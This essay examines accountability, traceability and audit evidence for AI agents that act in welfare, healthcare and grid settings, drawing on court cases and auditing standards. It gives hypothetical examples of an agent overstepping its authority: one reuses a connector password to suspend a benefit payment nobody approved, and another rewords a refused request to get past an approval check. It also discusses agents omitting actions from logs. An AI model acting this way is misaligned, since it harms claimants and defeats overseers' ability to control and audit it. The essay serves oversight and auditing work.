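Suppose the agency now removes the document agent's power to suspend payments and requires the caseworker to approve each suspension. She receives 400 recommendations in a working day of seven and a half hours, which gives her just over a minute for each. If 1% are wrong and she catches 90% of those, she will still approve about two wrongful suspensions every five-day week, and both will be recorded under her name.

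The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame in a similar way, but this protects the system and its owners rather than the person.

An article on AIhub argues that Elish's idea leaves out the work such a person does when nothing goes wrong. She continually corrects the system's errors, and the system gets the credit for being reliable. In the example, the agent is right 99% of the time, and after the caseworker's corrections only about one recommendation in 1,000 leads to a wrongful suspension. If the agency counts only final outcomes, it will think the agent is 99.9% accurate and may conclude that it can raise her quota. Recording each of her refusals would show how much of that accuracy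 comes from her corrections.

A disciplinary panel would need more than her signature to decide how much she should answer for. It would need to know whether the screen showed her the payslip or only the agent's summary, whether managers penalised her for working slowly, and whether an attentive colleague would have noticed the mistake within a minute. If she approved the suspension without opening a file that plainly contained a payslip, she bears some of the blame. Whoever set her quota should answer for the errors that no attentive person could catch at the speed it required.

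### A step nobody authorised

An agent can also exceed its authority partway through a task. Suppose the caseworker and her supervisor authorise the agents only to prepare recommendations, and then the recommendation queue stops working. The document agent looks for another way to finish the job, finds that the connector's password also works for suspensions, and stops the payment, which neither the caseworker nor her supervisor authorised.

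The case is harder when every step is permitted. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, warn that individually authorised steps can combine to produce an outcome that no one approved. The agency might let an agent mark old documents as expired and close files that contain no valid documents. If closing a file automatically stops the payment, the agent can cut off a claimant without using a power to suspend payments.

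In both versions the agency remains accountable for the suspension even though nobody authorised it, as the Australian bodies did for the jobseekers' cancellations. The agency may honestly tell a tribunal that nobody authorised it, but that only explains how the payment stopped and is no ground for withholding it.

### An airline and its chatbot

A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach to a chatbot's statement in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares. According to the chatbot's reply, he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. Another page of its website stated the policy correctly.

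Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That argument is a clear example of using a computer as a scapegoat. The tribunal rejected it and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether on an ordinary page or in a chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the information accurate, and awarded the customer, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

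Moffatt's screenshot of the chatbot's reply was enough for the tribunal, which did not need to know why the chatbot produced the wrong answer or which employee had approved it. The benefits claimant has weaker evidence because the decisive request passed between two computers she has never seen. The Moffatt decision is a small-claims ruling that does not bind other courts, and it concerned misleading words rather than an action by an agent. It still suggests that a tribunal may be unsympathetic to an organisation that disowns its own system.

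### Choosing the accountable principal

Cooper and colleagues note that the parties a legal or political system designates as accountable are not always directly responsible for the harm. Some are there because they can explain it, because they hold a senior position or because they can pay. A practical rule can combine these reasons with the concern for control that Matthias and the tracing condition share. It would look for the party with authority over the agent's use, knowledge of what the agent can do, the power to intervene and the capacity to make good the loss. In the original example, the answers might be:

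| Question | Caseworker | Agency | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had authority over the agent's use? | Only over the task she set | Yes, it chose the use and could have refused it | Only over what the contract left to it |
| Who knew what the agent could do? | Little beyond her training | As much as it tested or asked about | Most of the configuration |
| Who could intervene? | She could stop her own task | It could switch off the agents and restore the payment | It could change the configuration |
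| Who could make good the loss? | No | Yes | It could compensate the agency, but not restore the benefit |

The agency is the accountable principal here, even though the supplier knows more about the agents. Where the answers point to different parties, the claimant should be able to seek a remedy from the party that chose to use the agent and is able to provide one. That party can recover its costs from the others, so the claimant does not have to work out how their contracts divide responsibility. The test for disciplining an individual should be stricter, requiring that she knew or should have known of the danger and had a real chance to prevent the harm.

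"Knowledge" has to include what a party ought to have found out. Otherwise, the agency could avoid responsibility by never asking the supplier what the connector could do. The agency should also decide who will answer for the agents' actions before the agents start work, and give any manager it names the power to stop them. Without that power, the manager would be another person blamed for something they could not control.

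## Should untraceable systems be used where stakes are high?

An agency can name a manager to answer for its AI agents before it switches them on, but she can tell a claimant little if no record shows what the agents did or who authorised it. Some critics want public bodies to keep untraceable systems away from decisions about people's income, health or liberty. The *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017), from the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, recommended that core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, stop using "black box" AI and algorithmic systems. According to the institute's *AI experts want to end black box algorithms in government*, the term covered any system opaque to outside scrutiny. A welfare agency's system could therefore qualify if the agency keeps no records, or if it keeps excellent records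 but doesn't let outsiders see them.

The narrower argument against using untraceable systems where stakes are high has four premises:

1. An organisation may use a system where stakes are high only if people can contest its wrongful actions, and someone can correct those actions and answer for them.
2. Contesting, correcting and answering for an action require proof of what the system did and on whose authority.
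3. An untraceable system cannot supply that proof.
4. Nothing else does the work of that proof.

If all four premises are true, nobody should use an untraceable system where stakes are high. Anyone who disagrees has to reject or weaken at least one of them.

### The Houston teachers

In 2017, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered similar reasoning in a case about school teachers, not AI agents. From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical program licensed from the software company SAS. Nine teachers and their union sued. According to the court's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the program compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The district then divided the result by its standard error,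 a measure of statistical uncertainty, to get an index. A teacher at −1.99 was "below" average, and a teacher at −2.01 was "well below". The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between the two.

A low rating could end a teacher's career. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it evaluated principals on whether it met that goal.

A teacher who doubted her score could not check it. She received a general description of the method, a guide to reading her report, and a list of the students linked to her with the share of their teaching that she had done. She did not receive the scores of all the other students with whom the program compared her students, or the program's code, which SAS treated as a trade secret and withheld even from the district. The district conceded that any teacher who tried to reproduce her score would fail. The teachers'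 expert also failed, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get. The district never audited the scores or hired anyone to do it.

Finding a mistake would not have helped her much. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would cost money and might change every other teacher's result. The court pointed out that each score's accuracy therefore depended on the accuracy of all the others.

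The US Constitution forbids a state to deprive someone of property without due process of law, and a teacher's employment contract can count as property. Earlier court decisions had given a teacher facing dismissal the right to know the reasons in enough detail to show any error. The Houston judge, Stephen Smith, also relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed when they wanted them retested. An appeals court overturned the dismissals, finding that a description of the laboratory's usual methods could not replace the samples. Smith agreed that teachers needed a similar chance to test their scores.

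The district replied that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith accepted that SAS could keep its secrets, but wrote that if a public agency bases high-stakes employment decisions on secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets ...". This means the agency should stop using the system for those decisions.

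The ruling allowed the due process claim to go to trial and rejected the teachers' other claims. The two sides settled in October 2017. Education Week (2017) reported that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for termination, although it had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The teachers' union specified in AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement* that the district may not use a teacher's score to terminate her as long as she cannot independently test or challenge it. Earlier federal challenges to such scores had failed, according to Paige and Amrein-Beardsley (2020) in *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit*. Amrein-Beardsley had testified as an expert for the teachers.

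The Houston case supports only half of premise 2, the need for proof of what a system did. The teachers lacked proof of what the program had done with their students' scores. Nobody doubted on whose authority the district acted, because the dismissal letters explained that the school board had accepted the superintendent's recommendation. A complete record of who authorised a decision can therefore still leave the person harmed without the evidence needed to contest it. The other half, proof of authority, matters in cases like the benefits claimant's, where a suspension may be unlawful because no one with the power to order it did so.

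### A system that saves more lives than it costs

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients with a certain condition die in a hospital's emergency department. With a new diagnostic system the number falls to 80, but in five of those 80 deaths the system led doctors to the wrong treatment. The system keeps no records, so nobody knows which five, and their families cannot contest the decisions. Premise 1 implies that the hospital should not use the system, but without it 20 more of every 1,000 patients would die.

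A randomised trial can show whether the hospital's system saves lives by comparing death rates, without explaining any particular death, so a defender of the premise cannot argue that the hospital needs records to know this. The premise is too strong. The hospital example is persuasive because every patient who arrives has a better chance of surviving with the system than without it, and the hospital has no traceable system that works as well. The benefits claimant's position is different, because an agent with the power to stop her payment does not improve her own prospects, though it may shorten the queue for other people.

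Premise 1 therefore needs an exception for systems that give the people they endanger a large, well-tested benefit that no traceable system could give. Even then, records would be worth having. If the five deaths had a common cause, such as a scanner that one ward had set up differently, a hospital with records could find it.

### Compensation without proof

Strict liability, which Cooper and colleagues favour for some harms, seriously challenges premise 2. If an organisation that uses a system must pay for any harm the system causes, even without proof of fault or authorisation, the claimant may not care which caseworker entered what.

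She would still have to prove that the agency's agent stopped the payment and that she was entitled to it. The log may list an account that the agents share with a contractor's staff, which would make it uncertain whether an agent stopped the payment at all. A legislature could presume that the agency's system was the cause unless the agency proves otherwise. But the agency would then need good records to defend itself, so the rule might increase traceability instead of making it unnecessary.

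Compensation also leaves the cause of the mistake in place. If an agency saves £2 million a year by using agents and pays £200,000 for wrongful suspensions, it has little financial reason to find out why they happen. The Houston teachers asked for a declaration and an order against using the scores in decisions to end contracts, rather than damages, because a payment to one teacher would not have corrected her rating or anyone else's. Strict liability can replace proof of fault and authority when the aim is to compensate someone, but not when it is to correct a decision or prevent the next mistake.

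### Records with gaps

Most real systems are somewhere between traceable and untraceable, though Premise 3 treats them as one or the other. Nian and colleagues account for this by defining a system as auditable if it meets a set of thresholds, including one for the share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility. The thresholds depend on the use, and Nian and colleagues admit they give no empirical guidance on where to set them. An agency might claim that a system is good enough if 99% of its actions are traceable.

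Whether a small share of untraceable changes is acceptable depends on where the gaps in the records are. If the agency makes 200,000 payment changes a year, of which 2,000 are wrong and a random 2,000 are untraceable, about 20 would be both. But Nian and colleagues report that records of agents' work often omit failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers between agents, and mistakes seem likely to cluster at those points. If half of the wrong changes fell into the gaps, 1,000 people a year would face a mistake that nobody could trace.

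A record can also be nearly complete and still lack the information needed to check a rule. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field the record never includes, whether the system followed the rule is "undecidable" from the record, however many events it contains. Without a field for approvals, for example, ten million log entries cannot show that a supervisor ordered a single suspension.

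Reconstruction can fill some of the gaps. In the recovery experiments mentioned earlier, with four to six agents, Nian and colleagues used hidden statistical signals in the agents' text to attribute 82% to 87% of it to the right agent. When they removed all the agents' identifiers, a measure of attribution fell to between 21% and 25%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. The technique must be installed before the agents run, and it cannot establish whether they followed a policy. Premise 3 is therefore true of particular questions. A system is untraceable for any question that no one can answer from its records or a reliable reconstruction.

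### Insurance, reversal and human sign-off

Premise 4 is the easiest to doubt because organisations already manage many risks without tracing every action. Insurance, for example, ensures there is money to pay a victim even if the deployer goes bankrupt. But it has the same limits as strict liability, and an insurer may want records to price the risk and recover its payment from whichever company caused the loss.

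If staff can undo an action before it does harm, it matters less who authorised it. They still need a history of changes to know which action to undo and what the file contained before. Correction also has to be available in practice. In Houston a wrong score could be corrected in theory, but the district would not rerun the analysis for one person. The union's president identified twelve members who he said had lost their contracts over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or accepted other posts without termination proceedings, so no hearing tested their scores.

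The district also argued that a score was only one factor, which a hearing officer could choose whether to consider. The Houston court found it hard to believe that an officer could freely disregard the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher. The district also denied a claim that it made supervisors change their classroom ratings to match the scores. If it did, the human judgement that was supposed to check the program partly repeated its results.

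A person who signs off on a result may also not know what the software has left out. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American judges use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to. An informed and recorded approval would be valuable, but it could not replace the other parts of a trace.

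### Opaque models and untraceable actions

Performance testing is a better candidate for replacing a record of each action. If tests show that a system makes fewer mistakes than people do, requiring that record may seem excessive. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for years about a similar requirement, that people be able to understand a system's reasoning.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should not use black box models for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if a company keeps it secret. She disputes the common belief that such models are more accurate, at least for structured data such as age, income and criminal record. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared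 on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1%. In data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

She also objects to the usual compromise of using a second model to explain the first. An explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people it is wrong for.

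The philosopher Alex John London took a different position in 2019, observing that doctors routinely act without knowing why a treatment works, so opaque software is less unusual in medicine than its critics think. Doctors and regulators rely on evidence that a treatment is safe and effective. Prince and Savulescu build on this argument in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* They imagine a woman who has had pelvic pain for ten years. A black box recommends a treatment that helps 70% of patients for no known reason, while her doctor suggests another that comes with an explanation and a 50% chance of success. Prince and Savulescu think she can reasonably choose the first. In their view, such a system must be accurate and reliable to justify its use, but it doesn't have to explain its reasoning.

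London objects to giving up accuracy for an explanation, and Rudin claims that many high-stakes uses don't require that trade-off, so they agree on more than it may seem. Their disagreement is hardest to settle for language models, because Rudin's best evidence comes from structured data, and a caseworker's loosely worded instruction is unstructured. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2026) note in *When is it safe to introduce an AI system into healthcare?* that interpretable alternatives may be impossible for generative AI. Requiring an interpretable model for high-stakes use might exclude every agent built on a language model, but requiring traceability would not.

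Medicine can do without explanations partly because it keeps good records, so London's defence of opaque treatments doesn't extend to untraceable ones. Researchers can know that a treatment helps 70% of patients only because they recorded who received it and what happened to them. A doctor who prescribes a drug with an unknown mechanism still signs the prescription and writes down the dose. To rely on the results of a trial, a hospital likewise has to know which version of a program it used and for which patients.

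The worry about lost accuracy does not apply to record-keeping either. Replacing a complex model with a simpler one can change its predictions, but recording who asked for a prediction and what the software did with it usually does not, so a hospital can usually keep a log without making diagnoses worse. Recording reduces privacy and takes time, although the one delay that Nian and colleagues report is small.

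Several of Rudin's arguments do apply to untraceable systems. She points out that people make typing errors when they fill in the long COMPAS survey. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of surveys will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A defendant can find such a mistake only if someone has kept the entries and will show them to him. Rudin also describes a conflict of responsibility, in which a company profits from a score but suffers nothing when an error keeps someone in prison. A supplier whose agents leave no trace can likewise profit from them without bearing the consequences of their errors.

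Her preference for simple models does not carry over to traceability. Even a one-line rule that anyone can understand can't be traced to the person who switched it on if it runs from a shared account.

*Justifiability and AI* (2026) makes a newer argument for opaque systems. It distinguishes the reasons that led to a decision from the reasons that count in its favour, and concludes that people can trust a model they cannot explain as long as there are good reasons for its results. That may be true of a diagnosis, but good reasons for an action do not show that anyone authorised it. If the agency later discovers that the claimant earned too much to qualify, it has a good reason to stop her payment, but still no evidence that anyone with the power to stop it did so on Monday.

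Testing is also limited because its results describe a system's record over many cases and cannot prove that it handled a particular case correctly. The Houston court distinguished between whether a score measured good teaching and whether the program had calculated a particular teacher's score correctly from the right data. On the first question, one of the teachers' own experts conceded fairly good evidence of a correlation between the scores and a teacher's effect on students' test results. The judge allowed the district to use a "blunt tool" under the loose test of whether its policy was rational. The teachers had no way to answer the second question, and their due process claim survived.

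### Three cases

A patient arrives at a rural hospital with signs of a stroke. A clot-dissolving drug could save her if a clot is the cause, but it could kill her if she is bleeding into the brain. No radiologist will be available to read her scan for forty minutes. In trials, the hospital's program has read brain scans as accurately as radiologists, but it keeps no record of which version ran, what it displayed or who used it. The doctor should use the program, because the patient both bears the risk and stands to gain, and waiting could leave her disabled or dead.

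This is the exception to premise 1, and it is narrow. The doctor can photograph the screen and note the time, which takes less than a minute and removes much of the problem. The note is especially useful because a patient in her condition may be unable to consent, and her family may want to know afterwards what happened. The program was worth using on one night, but that is a poor reason for the hospital to buy it without a log, or to leave it without one for another year.

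Using an untraceable agent to stop benefits is harder to justify. The agency could have the agent prepare recommendations and require a supervisor to order each suspension under her own login. This would slow the work and may harm other claimants waiting for their first payment, but the agent could still sort files and request missing documents. The agency could also add a field for approvals to its log. Claimants have no reason to accept a risk that the agency could remove with ordinary software, so an untraceable agent should not stop benefits.

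Suppose a company running a regional electricity grid lets an agent open circuit breakers through an account that its engineers also use. If a breaker opens unexpectedly, control room staff cannot tell whether the agent, an engineer or an intruder with a stolen password opened it. The right response differs in each case, and staff may have only minutes to choose it. They therefore need a trace while the event is still happening, before there is anything to contest or compensate.

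Grids have long relied on automatic devices that disconnect a faulty line without asking anyone, but these are much easier to trace than an agent's improvised plan because they follow settings that an engineer chose for a known fault. Preventing blackouts would be a strong reason to use an untraceable agent if no traceable one could do it, but it is hard to see why recording an agent's identity would make it worse at the job. The company can let an untraceable system rank equipment for inspection, as the models in Rudin's New York project helped to do for that city's grid, but it should not let one operate the equipment.

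### How strict the bar should be

A rule against untraceable systems could take at least three forms. An absolute bar would forbid them wherever stakes are high. A bar unless justified would forbid them until the deployer showed good reason for an exception. The narrowest rule would forbid only irreversible actions. Applied to the three cases, they give different results:

| Rule | Stroke program | Benefits agent | Grid agent |
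|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute bar | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Bar unless justified | Allowed while no traceable program is available and as accurate | Forbidden, because the agency can add the missing records | Forbidden, for the same reason |
| Bar on irreversible actions | Forbidden, if advice that leads directly to treatment counts | Allowed, if staff can restore the payment in time | Forbidden from operating breakers |

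The stroke patient's case shows that a benefit can outweigh the loss of a way to contest and correct mistakes, so an absolute bar on untraceable systems cannot be justified in principle. Its supporters can still argue on practical grounds that agencies will claim an exception whenever records are inconvenient, and that a crude rule does less damage than a sensible one that everyone evades. That argument holds only if evasion would harm more people than the bar would, which could differ between a hospital and a benefits agency.

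The AI Now Institute's recommendation is less absolute than it sounds. The full text, in *Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies*, adds that such systems should "at a minimum" be open to public auditing, testing and review. The Houston settlement was also conditional, since the district could use scores again if teachers gained a way to test them.

A rule limited to irreversible actions works only if an organisation can tell in advance which actions it will be able to undo, and if the people affected notice the mistake, complain and get a correction before the harm becomes permanent. In the benefits case, the agency can restore a payment in seconds, but it cannot restore the flat that the claimant lost while she waited. The rule also doesn't account for how much good a system does, so it may forbid the stroke program, which is worth using, and allow the benefits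 agent, which is not.

A rule that bars untraceable systems unless their use is justified fits the three cases best. It resembles Rudin's proposed mandate, which would bar black boxes where an equally good interpretable model exists. She worries that her mandate could discourage useful work if governments applied it too broadly. That risk is smaller with traceability, because a deployer can usually add records to an existing system. Rudin also suggests a weaker rule, under which a company that introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are for the same task. Under an equivalent rule, an agency would publish the share of its high-stakes actions that it can trace to a person with authority.

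The conditional bar works only if someone can compare an untraceable system with the best traceable one, and the organisation that wants to use the system should not be the one to do it. The Houston district had no independent check on its scores and saw no need for one. The deployer should also have to prove its case, because the people at risk cannot see inside the system. Each exception should expire. The stroke program's supplier could probably add a log within months, and the hospital would then have no good reason to go without one.

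## When audit evidence is sufficient

A rule that bars untraceable systems from high-stakes use needs a test for whether a system's records are good enough. Financial auditors similarly have to decide how much evidence they need before giving an opinion on a company's accounts. Their standards define terms that auditors of AI agents can borrow, although the terms don't fit AI agents perfectly.

### What financial auditors count as enough

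In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of listed companies. Its *AS 1105* defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind her opinion, including information that contradicts the company's managers. Sufficiency is the quantity of that evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, which depends on its relevance and reliability. The international standard, ISA 500, defines these terms in almost the same way, as shown in the Irish regulator's version, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023).

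An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of error is higher and less when the evidence is better, but according to both standards, more evidence may not make up for poor quality. If every agent in the benefits agency signs in through one shared account, 10,000 log entries are no better than ten for identifying which agent stopped a payment.

The standards also give rough rules for judging reliability, which carry over to the benefits case:

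- A knowledgeable source outside the organisation is better than an internal one. The claimant's bank can confirm that no payment arrived, and it has no reason to protect the agency.
- Internal records are more reliable when the controls over them work. A log that the agents' administrators can edit deserves less trust than one they can't.
- Direct evidence is better than indirect evidence. An auditor who submits a test suspension without an approval, and watches the payment system refuse it, learns more than one who asks a manager whether it would.
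- Originals are better than copies. The payment system's database is a better source than a spreadsheet that someone exported from it.

The international standard adds that documents are more reliable than spoken accounts. It also states that all these rules have important exceptions, since an outside source may not know enough. For example, a bank may know that a payment did not arrive but not why.

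Answers to an auditor's questions are rarely enough evidence on their own. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor cannot conclude that a control works only because the company's staff say it does. If a manager says that supervisors approve every suspension, the auditor would need records to support that claim. According to IAASA, a refusal to answer can also be evidence.

Both standards are changing as more evidence becomes electronic. The US standard now covers electronic information that a company received from someone else and passes on to its auditor. The auditor has to find out where the information came from and test either whether the company altered it or the controls that should prevent this. The PCAOB (2025) applies the change to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. An agency that forwards its supplier's log files could also have altered them.

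The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising ISA 500, and its draft is open for comment until 15 December 2026, according to *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). The IAASB aims to finish the revision in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). Australia's standards board, the AUASB, summarises the draft in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, which the present standard only asks them to consider. The draft lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as the attributes of reliable information. It treats information as audit evidence only after an auditor has applied audit procedures to it. By that definition, the payment log that the claimant's lawyer receives is not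 yet audit evidence, because no auditor has tested it.

These standards fit a claimant's case imperfectly because they concern accounts as a whole. An auditor looks for material misstatements, meaning errors large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. A £200 error makes no difference to a company with £50 million in sales, but £200 may be all the claimant has to live on for a fortnight. An auditor could correctly report that the agency's suspensions were in order overall without knowing whether this one was. The auditor therefore has to specify whether the conclusion is about one action or all of them before asking whether the evidence is sufficient.

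### Reasonable and limited assurance

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on subjects other than past financial information, so an auditor could use it to examine an agency's AI agents. It distinguishes reasonable assurance from limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states her opinion directly. For limited assurance, she does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports whether anything has come to her attention that suggests a material misstatement.

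For the benefits agency, a reasonable-assurance report might read, "In our opinion, supervisors approved the September suspensions in all material respects." A limited-assurance report might read, "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that they did not." A lawyer could easily mistake one for the other, but an auditor who examined little may honestly write the weaker sentence about an agency with serious problems. The standard still requires limited assurance to be meaningful, so an auditor who has done almost nothing cannot give it.

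Both levels depend on the auditor's professional judgement rather than a fixed percentage or number of tests. If she cannot obtain enough evidence for either and a qualified conclusion would not be adequate, she must decline to give a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw from the engagement.

### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues propose a framework for agents that breaks the auditor's judgement into measurable parts. They write a verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where the letters stand for the action, its context, whether it complied with a rule, who or what was responsible, and the protection of the record. Each part has one or two measures of whether the evidence exists and is good enough, and some also have a measure of the audit's speed or cost.

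| Part of the verdict | Measures | Evidence in the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Action (s) | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of required fields that survive for each recorded action | An entry for the suspension, with the claim number and the exact request |
| Context (c) | Share of the phases of the work that the record covers; total amount missing | Earlier attempts, refusals, retries, approvals and handovers |
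| Compliance (ν) | Share of rules that the record can decide; time from a violation to its discovery | The fields needed to check whether a supervisor approved the suspension |
| Responsibility (r) | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of the recovered chain | Links from the payment system through both agents to the caseworker |
| Integrity (σ) | Strength of protection, on a four-step scale from none to digital signatures; time and computing needed to check it | Proof that nobody changed the entry after Monday |

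Coverage and fidelity can differ widely for the same action. If 1,000 suspensions took place and the log includes 950, its coverage is 95%. If each of those entries has only six of the eight fields an auditor needs, its fidelity is 75%. An entry that reads "payment changed" without a claim number adds to coverage but does not help the claimant.

Context matters because a suspension can look proper in isolation. Suppose the payment system refused the document agent's first request, the agent changed the reason from "payslip unreadable" to "payslip missing", and a supervisor approved the second request. The final entry would show an approved suspension, and only a record of the first attempt would lead an auditor to ask whether the agent changed the reason to get around a check. A phase that never took place can also look the same as one that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues leave this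 problem unsolved, but suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may help.

A high score on four of the five parts cannot make up for failure on the fifth. The other four depend on integrity, because a complete record of the suspension proves little if an administrator could have rewritten it afterwards. The framework covers only rules that a machine can check, so it can handle "a supervisor must approve each suspension" but not "staff must treat claimants fairly".

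### A log without an approval field

Suppose the agency gives the lawyer this entry from its log:

```
time:    2026-10-05 10:12:07
agent:   document-agent
action:  suspend_payment
claim:   C-20817
reason:  proof_of_income_missing
result:  accepted
```

The rule allows an agent to suspend a payment only after a supervisor has approved it. The log entry is the same whether a supervisor approved the suspension at 10.05 or no supervisor ever saw the file. An auditor who reads only this log therefore cannot tell which happened, even with more time or better software.

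The rule is therefore undecidable from this log. Nian and colleagues prove that this is the case when the required field is absent from every step that could help to decide the rule, including the approval itself. They acknowledge that the result is not deep, but its practical effect is large because many rules can depend on the same field. Without an approval field, the auditor also can't check that the supervisor was someone other than the caseworker, that approval came before the suspension, or that two people approved any suspension above £500.

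A blank approval field can be as unhelpful as a missing one. If the software leaves the field blank both when there is no approval and when its connection to the approvals system fails, the auditor can't tell whether the rule was broken. Writing "none" whenever there is no approval would show the breach.

The result applies to a particular record, so another record may supply what is missing. The supervisor's screen might have its own database, with an approval for claim C-20817 at 10.05. The auditor could combine the two records if both use the same claim number and their clocks agree. But if nobody recorded approvals anywhere in October, adding a field for them in November will not settle the claimant's case.

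The greater danger is that someone treats a result as good when the evidence doesn't justify any verdict. A compliance program that searches the log for entries marked "unapproved" will find none, and a manager may report that the agency followed the rule every time. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) describes a method for checking tests of AI agents. The method tries to prevent this error by specifying in advance what evidence each claim requires. In a trial on 30 new transactions, it distinguished cases with complete evidence from those where the final record was missing and those where the checker could not open private data.

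Nian and colleagues report a small delay for record-keeping, based on a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy, asks a person to approve it if necessary, and records the request and the decision. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, not counting the time a person takes to decide. Some of the same researchers built the program. It records which agent made a call more reliably than it records who started the chain.

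### What a clean sample can show

Suppose the agency adds an approval field. An auditor checks a random sample of suspensions and finds that each has a supervisor's approval. Her sample may still have missed some unauthorised suspensions by chance.

If the true rate is p, the chance that one randomly chosen suspension is authorised is 1 − p. The chance that n of them all are is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the sample is a small part of the total. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the auditor can set this chance at 5%:

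(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the true rate, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the "rule of three".

If an auditor samples 299 suspensions and finds none unauthorised, the sample supports the claim that fewer than 1% of all suspensions were unauthorised. If the true rate were 1% or more, a sample of that size would contain no unauthorised suspensions less than 5% of the time. One unauthorised suspension among the 299 would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6%. To support a claim of fewer than 0.1%, the auditor needs a sample of 2,995 with none unauthorised.

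Even the larger sample cannot rule out many unauthorised changes. An agency that makes 200,000 payment changes a year makes a million in five years, and at a rate of 0.1%, up to 1,000 of them could be unauthorised. That may be tolerable for changes to claimants' postal addresses but not for decisions that stop their income.

Sampling is weakest when an action is both rare and severe. If exactly one of the million changes was unauthorised, a sample of 2,995 has about a 0.3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check 950,000. It would be simpler to check them all, since a computer can compare every suspension with a list of approvals. The PCAOB standard lists automation as one reason for examining every item, along with significant risks that other methods cannot address. Human auditors can then use samples for questions that a computer can't settle as easily,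 such as whether supervisors opened the claimant's file before they approved a suspension.

The 3/n calculation depends on random selection. If a manager chooses 299 files to show the auditor, or the auditor picks files that look suspicious, the auditor can't draw definite conclusions about the rest. The calculation also applies only to the period sampled. If the supplier replaces the model in November, a clean sample from September is poor evidence about December.

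### Checking the log against the payment system

A random sample from the log also can't test all suspensions if the log leaves some out. An omitted suspension has no chance of being selected, however large the sample is. Financial auditors face the same problem with unpaid bills. Checking the debts in a company's books won't show whether it has understated what it owes, as IAASA explains. The auditor has to start elsewhere, for example with suppliers' statements or later payments.

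*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) applies this reasoning to agents. It assumes that an agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their records but never invent any. If they omit a forbidden action, their log is the same as if the action had never happened. The remedy is to compare the log with a record that they do not write. Checking the logged actions against the outside record tests whether they took place, and checking the actions in the outside record against the log tests whether the log is complete.

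Suppose the agents' log lists 1,180 suspensions for September and the payment system lists 1,204. The auditor matches them by claim number and time:

| | In the payment system | Not in the payment system |
|---|---|---|
| **In the agents' log** | 1,176 | 4 |
| **Not in the agents' log** | 28 | Unknown |

The four suspensions that appear only in the agents' log may be requests that the payment system refused. The 28 that appear only in the payment system are more serious, because each one stopped someone's money and the agents' log does not record it. They make up 2.3% of the suspensions in the payment system. If none of the 28 had an approval, the true rate of unauthorised suspensions would be at least 2.3%, even though a clean sample of 299 from the agents' log appeared to show a rate below 1%.

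Comparing totals would not have been enough. There are 32 entries with no match, but the totals differ by only 24 because the four on one side partly cancel the 28 on the other. Two logs could have the same total and still differ on hundreds of claimants.

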